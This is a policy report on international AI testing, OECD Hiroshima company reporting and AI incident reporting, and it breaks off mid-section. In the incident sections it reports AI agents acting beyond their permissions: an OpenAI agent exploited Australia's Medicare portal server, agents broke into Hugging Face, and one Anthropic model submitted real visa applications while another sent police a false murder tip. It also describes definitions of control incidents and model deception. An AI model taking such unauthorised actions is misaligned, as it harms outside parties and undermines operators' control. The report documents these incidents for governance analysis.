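The most useful finding for other testers was how much results varied between attempts. Each model had ten attempts at each puzzle. In the easier set, one model solved 57% of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so for 49%. The uncertainty in the results fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This is a reason for caution about the fraud and data-leak scores, which came from a single run for each combination of language and model. The multilingual exercise also relied on single runs, although Singapore had first repeated the English test three times and got consistent results.

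The US institute, CAISI, is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise, but the hacking group used a version of the harder puzzle set that CAISI had prepared. The Network does not seem to have published a fourth joint exercise.

### From joint tests to written guidance

In December 2025 CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego to discuss what they could agree on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the eight points they published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so others can repeat the work, and match the set-up to the purpose, such as measuring the model's best or usual performance. They should check quality, for example by reading transcripts, and report each evaluation separately, with headline findings that non-specialists can follow. They should also state how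 uncertain their results are and take account of other languages and cultures.

Most of this is ordinary good scientific practice, which a government is unlikely to object to. Several points correspond to problems from the exercises, such as the different prompts in the pilot and the weaker safeguards outside English. Members described the agreement differently at home. The British institute wrote about trust and confident adoption. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, called the consensus "preliminary" in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) and said the purpose of US participation was to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

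The members completed a longer document in time for their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), named after the Network's new initials, is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests that a computer marks automatically. The AI Security Institute divides its advice into four parts:

- Evaluators should define what they want to measure, then choose a benchmark that measures it. They should check that the benchmark is not too easy and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.
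- Scores should be comparable. Evaluators should mark every model's answers in the same way, but they may need to prompt models differently if they want to know what each can do at its best.
- They should work on "capability elicitation", which means adjusting prompts and other settings until the model performs at the level relevant to the question. They should record every change and its effect.
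- They should keep proper logs while running the test, and look for common bugs.

The second and third parts directly address the SQuAD problem of 2024. The document also advises evaluators to check automated marking against human marks on a representative sample, which the multilingual exercise had shown was necessary.

Much of the document draws on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guide to automated benchmark tests. The Network's members took their test design principles from it and refer readers to it for detail on setting objectives and choosing benchmarks. They intended their text to complement the American one with more specific advice for third-party evaluators, particularly on elicitation. This overlap does little harm, since the members built on the American guide and wrote for a narrower audience. It also benefits the United States, because nine other members have now endorsed an approach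 based heavily on an American draft.

The larger weakness is that the guidance doesn't explain how to interpret results or cover red-teaming, agent testing, studies of human uplift or tests of how a model tends to behave, which are the methods most useful to a government for judging danger. The members have therefore agreed first on the cheapest and least informative kind of test, and they plan to turn to agents next.

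The February text also listed five open questions, and three members have since published answers to one each:

- Singapore took the question of how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. Its institute recommends realistic test environments, and measures that capture how a system reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself.
- Canada wrote on what evaluators should disclose. It argues for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, while withholding details such as data on chemical weapons or successful jailbreaks.
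- France considered what to do when time, computing power and expertise are short. It advises evaluators to ask first which decision the test will inform, then to start with light tests and go deeper only where those show a signal.

The remaining questions are whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm, and how flexible report templates should be.

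UK AISI has meanwhile started similar work, but for the companies that build the models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it set out to develop practices for these companies and said it did not want to make them compulsory. It named as a partner a US "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which may be a new name for CAISI.

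### Staff, money and access

The members differ greatly in size. The British institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing, while CAISI will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to a New York Times article in The Indian Express. *ΗΠΑ*, an article on the Greek news site Reporter.gr, puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million, nearly nine times CAISI's at the same exchange rate. Even so, most British staff can earn no more than £145,000 a year, and many turned down far larger offers from AI companies.

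A safety institute can't buy access to a model that its developer hasn't released. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill. Its researchers also receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Even so, when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public because of its hacking abilities, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement.

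CAISI's position is similar. In August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Three months later, the US and UK institutes published results from their pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes a description of these as "separate but complementary tests". The results came out a day before the Network published its pilot on school maths and reading comprehension.

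President Trump extended the voluntary approach in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The order encourages but doesn't require developers to give the federal government early access to models, and it expressly rules out a licensing system, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", according to Pillsbury, another law firm. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

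TechTarget (2026) questioned whether the scheme would be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies. The order also gave intelligence and security officials a large role in work that CAISI had mostly done, and CAISI's parent agency is only one of several involved. If Pillsbury's reading is right, US agencies can see a model a month before anyone else outside the company, which is close to what American officials reportedly asked for in September.

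### The models withheld from the UK

In late September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until US agencies had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An unnamed senior US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

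Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that his staff had not had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a group of US organisations. De Zoete added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The British government said it was working closely with Washington and both companies, which neither confirmed nor denied the request.

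The letter establishes that the British institute did not receive one model, but not why. Anthropic may have been complying with the White House, or it may have chosen on its own to start with US agencies. The US official's claim of a standing policy is hard to assess because the British institute had received both the original Mythos and GPT-6 Astra. Both cases would fit a rule that US agencies go first if those agencies had already finished their tests, in which case the rule had little effect on the UK before Mythos 5.1.

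On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request. Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in a speech that the government had worked with the US "to retain access" for the institute before release. By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that access had ever stopped. NDTV Profit reported that when Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". None of these accounts quotes a named US official on the request or its withdrawal.

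### Does the Network itself test models?

In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement*, members planned to build common best practices for testing, and said this work "may include" joint exercises. The founders did not set the Network up as a testing body, but eight of its ten members have run models in at least one joint exercise. The other two, Canada and Kenya, have helped with translation, marking and analysis. Singapore and the UK have done the most. All the models that members named were already public, and each time members said they cared more about methods than about what the models could do.

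In December 2026 the UK institute, working alone, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

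The institute cautioned that the simulated company had no human defenders, some standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. But it also called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models could do, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

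The institute and SpecterOps, an American security company, designed the test, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the test network's defences. The models ran with their safeguards disabled, which outsiders can rarely arrange for a closed model without the developer's help. The Network provided neither the test nor this access. Its own exercises on agents used public puzzle sets and simulated tools, and the guidance it completed in July does not cover tests like Zero Energy.

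The members mostly share methods and software. The pilot used Singapore's Moonshot platform and the UK's Inspect, and in July 2025 the British, European and Australian teams worked from CAISI's code for the harder puzzles. An institute without its own access to unreleased models can use all of these tools, but mostly to test models that are already public.

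## How does company reporting to the OECD relate to government testing of models?

Government testers run a model and record what it does. Companies that report to the OECD describe how they manage risk, and nobody checks their answers. The tests and reports sometimes overlap, because a company may mention that an AI safety institute has tested its models, but they mostly provide different evidence about different groups of companies.

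### The code and the questionnaire

The Hiroshima code sets out eleven actions. In short, a developer of advanced AI should:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release
2. find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release
3. publish what each system can do, where it fails and what it is suitable for
4. share information and report incidents
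5. adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks
8. do research that reduces risks to society, safety and security
9. build systems that help with global problems such as climate change and disease
10. support and adopt international technical standards
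11. control the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

At first the G7 had no way to tell who was applying the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, it asked the OECD to find one, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD piloted a questionnaire that year and launched it on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The table shows the questionnaire's seven themes and the actions each covers, based on the 2025 form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. The OECD kept the same themes in 2026, and the example questions paraphrase both versions.

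| Theme | Actions | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | Do outsiders red-team your systems? |
| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | How do you secure the environments in which you test AI? |
| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Do you publish what your systems can and can't do? |
| Organisational governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Does your board oversee AI risk? |
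| Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | How do users know that they are dealing with AI? |
| Research and investment | 1, 7, 8 | What safety research do you do or fund? |
| Advancing human and global interests | 9 | Do you support digital education? |

The OECD organised the form around how companies work rather than around the code. Action 10, on technical standards, comes up under five themes. To check whether a company follows Action 4, on sharing information and reporting incidents, a reader has to collect answers from four themes.

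### What happens to a report

Any organisation that develops, provides or uses advanced AI can file a report, as long as it is in an eligible country. Infosys has filed from India, so the country doesn't have to belong to the G7 or the OECD. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has filed twice.

Filers have to answer every question, attest that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge, and file again each year. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff then check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links work. They may ask for supporting information, which they don't publish, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD publishes the reports in full and warns on the same page that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them beforehand.

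Participants also appear on a public list called the "HAIP Brand", after the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD states that being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. It can remove an organisation that misses the yearly deadline, gives untrue information or acts contrary to its own report. Since staff don't check the answers, someone else, perhaps a journalist, a regulator or an AI safety institute, would first have to uncover false information or a breach.

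It is unclear how strictly the OECD applies these rules. At the end of November 2026, its page of published reports still included SoftBank, Preferred Networks and AI21, whose only reports dated from March and April 2025. But that page is partly an archive, so the OECD may still have removed all three from the brand list.

### The first round

The first 19 reports appeared in April 2025, and the total reached 25 by the end of the year. The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, came out in September and covers only the 20 reports that had arrived by then. The filers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as Japanese technology and telecoms companies such as NTT and Fujitsu.

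The OECD (2025) found that many of these organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risk, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help staff understand how a model behaves. Larger technology companies were generally further ahead, particularly on risks to society as a whole. These findings are based on companies' own reports, so larger companies could equally appear further ahead because they have more people to write them.

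The answers were also hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributed their wide variation partly to the unstructured form, in which 38 of the 39 questions called for answers in the company's own words. OpenAI wrote several paragraphs on most subjects, whereas nearly every answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) directs the reader to the Transparency Hub on the company's own website. Anthropic may well have published as much as OpenAI did, but readers have to leave the OECD's site to find out.

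Few companies took part, considering that the G7 had sponsored the process. In *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, the French trade magazine Alliancy called the first year's results modest and compared the framework to a language still looking for speakers.

### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD launched its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It wanted comparable answers and more participation from small and medium-sized companies. Organisations first state whether they develop models, build applications on them or use those applications. Each question is marked with the roles for which it is most relevant. Many questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation.

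Some of the questions are new. Companies have to explain how they decide that a severe risk has become unreasonable, and who has the authority to release a model. Those with AI agents are asked how they control them, for instance by limiting the tools an agent can use or requiring a person to approve sensitive actions. Companies can also choose to estimate the staff time and money they spend on compliance.

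The OECD has also added a question about government testing. Companies that use independent red teams are asked whether any "national AI safety / security institutes of the AISI network" take part. (The Network had changed its name five months earlier.) Companies can answer only yes or no, with no space to name the institute or the model, or to summarise what the testers found. A company whose safeguards failed the test would therefore give the same answer as one whose safeguards held.

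The OECD now asks companies for slightly less about their test results in general. In 2025 it asked whether they published the "details and results" of their safety evaluations, while the equivalent box in 2026 is for a "summary of results".

Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026. Sixteen came from organisations that had also filed in 2025, if an unnamed American entry is Google. Nine of the 31 were French, up from none in 2025, probably because France held the G7 presidency and promoted the framework. No organisation from the United Kingdom or Italy, both G7 members, has filed in either round.

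The new form has produced its clearest figures so far on AI agents. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Of those 26, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. One of the eight was a company with fewer than ten employees, so thoroughness doesn't depend entirely on size.

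The OECD planned to base its next analysis on reports filed by 1 September 2026. It has since moved the cut-off to 15 January 2027, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026). By the end of November, four more reports had appeared, all from little-known organisations.

### Which leading developers filed?

When it launched version 2.0, the OECD (2026) published the names of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. Only about 20 of them had filed a report by the end of November. Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer, had pledged but not filed. Amazon had also pledged, but its only report dates from October 2025. Meta and xAI had neither pledged nor filed, and no Chinese developer had filed.

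Government testing covers a different set of companies from OECD reporting. In May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The last column of the table includes only these five agreements.

| Developer | Filed in 2025 | Filed in 2026, to the end of November | Agreement with CAISI |
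|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2024 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2024 |
| Google | Yes | Probably | 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 2026 |
| xAI | No | No | 2026 |
| Amazon | Yes | No, but pledged | – |
| Cohere | No | Yes | – |
| Mistral AI | No | No, but pledged | – |
| Meta | No | No | – |
| DeepSeek | No | No | – |

Four companies report to the OECD and also let the US government test their models. xAI allows this testing but doesn't report to the OECD, while Cohere, a Canadian developer, reports to the OECD but has no such testing agreement with the US government.

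Institutes can also test a model without its developer's agreement when anyone can download it, whether or not the developer answers the OECD questionnaire. The Network's joint exercises used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large, so governments have published test results for models from two companies that have never filed a report.

### What OpenAI reported and what the British institute found

OpenAI is a good case for comparing company reports with government test results, since it has filed in both reporting rounds and the British institute has published detailed results on its models. In its first-round filing, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, examined GPT-4o before its release. It also named the US and UK institutes, along with METR and Apollo Research, which tests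 models for deceptive behaviour, as providing "an additional layer of validation for key risks".

OpenAI referred readers to its system cards, which it publishes with new models, for results. Its two examples were Apollo's tests of whether the o1 model would scheme and METR's tests of how well o1 worked on its own. It didn't mention any finding by either government institute or identify the models they had tested.

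OpenAI reported that if a model scores "High" for a dangerous capability, its internal policy requires sufficient safeguards before release. If the model scores "Critical", the policy requires them before any further development. OpenAI also described software that detects misuse, monitoring after release, and action against users who break the rules, but it gave no figures for how often any of these fail.

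By contrast, the British institute's results on Zero Energy, its simulated company network, give success rates, times and costs but little information about safeguards, which were switched off. A reader could not have predicted those figures from OpenAI's report, or that one model would fail every time and its successor would always succeed.

OpenAI's report covers subjects that the institute's test leaves out, including the company's rules for deciding on a release and its policies on copyright, privacy, child safety and elections. But neither source shows how likely a hostile user is to get past the safeguards and use the model for a real attack, which is probably the most important question for the public. The institute measured the model's capability without the safeguards, and OpenAI described its safeguards but didn't measure how well they work.

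BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of a company announcement, states that the British institute began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025, including those of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. CAISI tested OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and looked for security flaws in its agents. A yearly report to the OECD would be a natural place for OpenAI to explain what both institutes found and what it fixed, but the reporting form has no question about this.

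The comparison is limited because OpenAI filed both of its reports before the institute published the Zero Energy results, and the first report is 20 months older than those results. OpenAI therefore couldn't have discussed the results in either report, and the results don't contradict anything it wrote. The gap also shows that a yearly report is a poor fit for a company that releases several models a year.

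Company and government testing can also rely on the same outside firm. In 2025 OpenAI named SpecterOps as a partner that simulates attacks on its systems, and SpecterOps later helped the British institute design Zero Energy. Both presumably chose it because few firms can do this work. Because of this overlap, the two are not fully independent checks.

### Can one report also serve the EU and California?

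The largest developers also have legal duties to disclose how they manage risk. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice for these models can use it to show that they comply. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state.

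A Hiroshima report cannot legally replace any of these documents. The OECD tells filers that taking part does not count as compliance with other frameworks. The practical question is how much of the work a company can reuse.

*Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports a comparison of version 2.0 of the Hiroshima form with the EU rules by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. CeSIA estimated that 80% of the questions touched on EU requirements, and that 58% of those showed strong or partial alignment. That is 46% of all questions, so a company that had done its EU paperwork would have a useful start on somewhat less than half of the form. Ségerie and Salter regard this as good news for companies in the EU market. They mainly describe companies reusing material from the legal documents in the voluntary report. That makes sense, because the EU code requires detailed information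 about particular models, much of which goes to the regulator, while a Hiroshima report describes a whole company to the public.

The EU rules were already influencing reports before the OECD revised the form. Hersey noted that companies in the first round emphasised EU legislation as a source of their approach to governance. Version 2.0 of the form lists the EU code, but not SB 53, among the frameworks a company can tick.

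Developers already seem to write one main document for regulators and refer to it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" that is separate from the company's voluntary safety policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the EU code singles out. It also has a section on "critical safety incidents", the term used in SB 53. OpenAI apparently designed it to satisfy both the EU code and SB 53.

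For companies like these, a Hiroshima report is little extra work, especially if they fill it mostly with links, as Anthropic did in 2025. Readers also gain less from it, since the main document is already public. The report adds more when it comes from a company outside the EU and Californian rules on frontier models, such as a French software firm or a Japanese telecoms operator. That may be the best argument for the OECD recruiting smaller organisations, although the G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced systems.

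### Do self-reports flatter their authors?

Companies choose what to write in their reports under the framework, and nobody checks it. This is a bigger problem because the questions mostly concern practices, not outcomes. A company can truthfully tick the box for monitoring its agents even if the monitoring misses most problems. One box in a list of safeguards for the lawful use of data is for companies whose training is a "non-consumptive use" of the material, which is closer to a legal argument about copyright than to a safeguard. Microsoft, which has filed in both rounds, was also part of the OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia. Companies know what is practical to report, but they are unlikely to propose questions that would embarrass them.

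An outside grader's results point to a different kind of distortion. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has reviewers grade developers on safety. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic received the highest overall grade and OpenAI led on risk assessment. The three companies with failing grades were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which has filed a report. Even if every report is accurate, then, the collection as a whole makes the industry look more careful than it is, because the weakest companies are missing. (Meta came fourth without filing, so the pattern isn't perfect.)

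Companies sometimes publish unflattering information about themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also withdrew the more favourable safety verdict it had given itself in February. Anthropic made these admissions in a report that discusses what actually happened, not in answer to an OECD question.

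Defenders of the framework reply that it was never meant to be an audit, and that its value lies in letting companies compare themselves with others, learn from them and organise their own work. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) concluded that the first round had been useful to companies internally and externally. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes internal benefits reported by participants. Salesforce, which has filed twice, makes the case for reporting in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Most of this praise comes from filers or from the government that started the process, and companies that found reporting useless would be less likely to mention it.

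The argument about comparison is stronger for version 2.0 than it was for the first form. Russo and Choi's finding that only eight of 26 organisations assess the whole system around an agent would have been difficult to extract from pages of free text. The finding is also unflattering, and it gives the other 18 a specific practice to copy. Companies have little reason to exaggerate in the same direction on every question, so the differences between their answers may be informative even if the answers are too favourable overall. It is harder to establish whether anyone learns from these differences. Good evidence would be a company that changed a practice after reading a competitor's report.

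Some people in the field want something stricter. Rebecca Finlay heads Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations. She said in July 2026 that the field lacks "a verified, shared baseline of what good practice actually looks like". At the first UN Dialogue, Partnership on AI announced a hub where organisations will document their responsible AI practices, and a yearly independent assessment of the results. The hub will open to the public in spring 2027.

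The independent assessment would add something the OECD doesn't offer, but the hub seems to duplicate the OECD's reporting. It will ask many of the same organisations to describe much the same practices. Partnership on AI presents it as the first public record of its kind, although the OECD had begun publishing reports more than a year earlier. Partnership on AI could avoid most of the extra work by starting from the OECD's reports and focusing on checking them.

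The G7's leaders have done little to encourage companies to file. Tanner and colleagues point out that when the leaders met at Évian in June 2026, less than three weeks after the launch of version 2.0, their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. France had invited executives from six leading AI companies to the summit, including Meta and Mistral, neither of which had filed a report. Mentioning the process in a declaration wouldn't have forced them to file, but the G7 has no stronger means of persuading companies to follow a voluntary code.

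## Who collects and shares reports of AI incidents?

Several bodies collect reports of AI incidents separately. The OECD compiles a public list from news coverage. The EU and California require developers to report the most serious incidents confidentially, and in October 2026 the White House told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. These channels define an incident differently, so an event may qualify under one but not the others.

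A breach in Australia tested most of them. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tips from the public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Channel | What triggers a report | Who files | Who sees it | Compulsory? |
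|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | News coverage of harm or plausible harm from AI | Nobody; software collects articles | Everyone | No |
| OECD common reporting framework | Decided by whoever adopts the form | Anyone the adopter invites | Decided by the adopter | No |
| Hiroshima code, Action 4 | "Incidents", without a definition | Developers | No fixed recipient | No |
| AI safety institutes | Whatever the developer and institute agree | Developers | The institute | No |
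| EU AI Act | Serious harm, such as a death | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Developers of frontier models | State emergency office | Yes |
| White House demand, October 2026 | Any incident involving a company's model | AI companies | US government and those affected | In the White House's view, but with no stated penalty |

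### How the OECD finds incidents

The OECD opened its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in November 2023. The software scans many news articles each day, uses language models to pick out those that describe harm or plausible harm from an AI system, and groups articles about the same event into one entry. Anyone can search the monitor, and because it doesn't depend on companies' cooperation, it lists failures that developers would rather not publicize.

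The OECD's incident monitor records an event only after a journalist has written about it, which skews the collection. The monitor began with articles in English, so a faulty welfare algorithm in a country with little English-language press was less likely to be recorded than a chatbot scandal in California. Entries also increase when editors take more interest in AI, even if AI does no more harm than before. The monitor is weakest on events inside AI companies, because journalists usually hear of these only when the company tells them.

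In February 2025 the OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which sets out a form for collecting incidents directly. The form has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The person filing a report describes the event, its severity and the kind of harm it did, and can add details about the AI system, the people affected and the industry. Because few fields are mandatory, a small agency could use the form, and a national authority could add its own questions and still compare the core answers with those of other countries.

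The OECD meant the framework as a template for other organisations' reporting schemes, and no government has to use it. Its criteria centre on harm, so it suits a biased hiring tool or a car crash better than a case where an agent does something alarming but causes little damage. A completed form on the Medicare breach would have recorded minor harm, but the harm was not what worried the Australian government.

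### What developers have promised or are obliged to report

In Action 4 of the Hiroshima code, the G7 asks developers to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents to one another, governments, civil society and academics. It did not define an incident, set a deadline or name anyone to receive the reports. The Hiroshima reporting framework adds little, since its questions mostly cover how a company handles incidents in general.

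AI safety institutes hear about incidents through their relationships with developers. Their agreements are mainly about testing, but some cover more. Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with Singapore's government also includes technical exchanges on incident response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. The Network has no common system for members to share information about incidents, and the guidance it completed in July deals only with testing.

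The EU's AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most powerful general-purpose models. Providers of those models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines that run from when a company learns that its model was involved: two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

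California's SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm (the law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident)
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
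- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. The state exempts these reports from its public records law. From 2027 it will publish a yearly summary without names.

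The American federal demand came after two episodes at Anthropic. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, in May and August. In the other, a different Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

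On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had set up five days earlier, told all AI companies to disclose incidents at once and repair any harm, and said this was "not optional". (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear.

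The task force's later actions suggest that the demand is not yet legally binding. Its members discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting on 15 October, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). They assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build the system through which companies will report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Two days later Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, cited the visa applications as a reason it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). A company that doesn't report risks angering the administration and perhaps losing government contracts, but no fine has been announced. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

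Three US agencies, NIST (whose AI testing centre worked on the text), the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, have published voluntary advice that contains the most useful definition so far. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. A near miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in ordinary cybersecurity a computer system is the target.

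A control incident counts even if no outsider suffers harm, whereas the EU and California require serious harm or, in one of California's four cases, an increased risk of catastrophe. But the agencies left out actions that an attacker induces, for example by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. They also wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga objected that this leaves out the organisations whose systems the agents enter. He wrote that four developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. His firm sells security to such organisations, but his criticism fits the Medicare case well.

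### How news of the Medicare breach travelled

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal. It found that it could send instructions to the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

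The company noticed none of this in June. It found the breach during a review of old agent runs that it began after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told The Straits Times that the review covered 50 petabytes of data and that AI flagged material for people to examine. He admitted that the company should have moved "a lot faster" once it identified the Australian case.

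OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 on a Thursday morning about what it called a "security vulnerability". Staff saw the email the next afternoon in a daily inbox check and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email, according to Information Age. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for several weeks.

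OpenAI's choice of inbox made some sense, because security researchers who find a hole in a website normally write to an address like this one, and the owner fixes the hole. But the email also reported that an AI agent had found the hole and used it without permission. The inbox was a channel to the target of the incident, and its staff could do little about the agent that caused it. The officials who could do something did not read the inbox.

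The other channels did no better:

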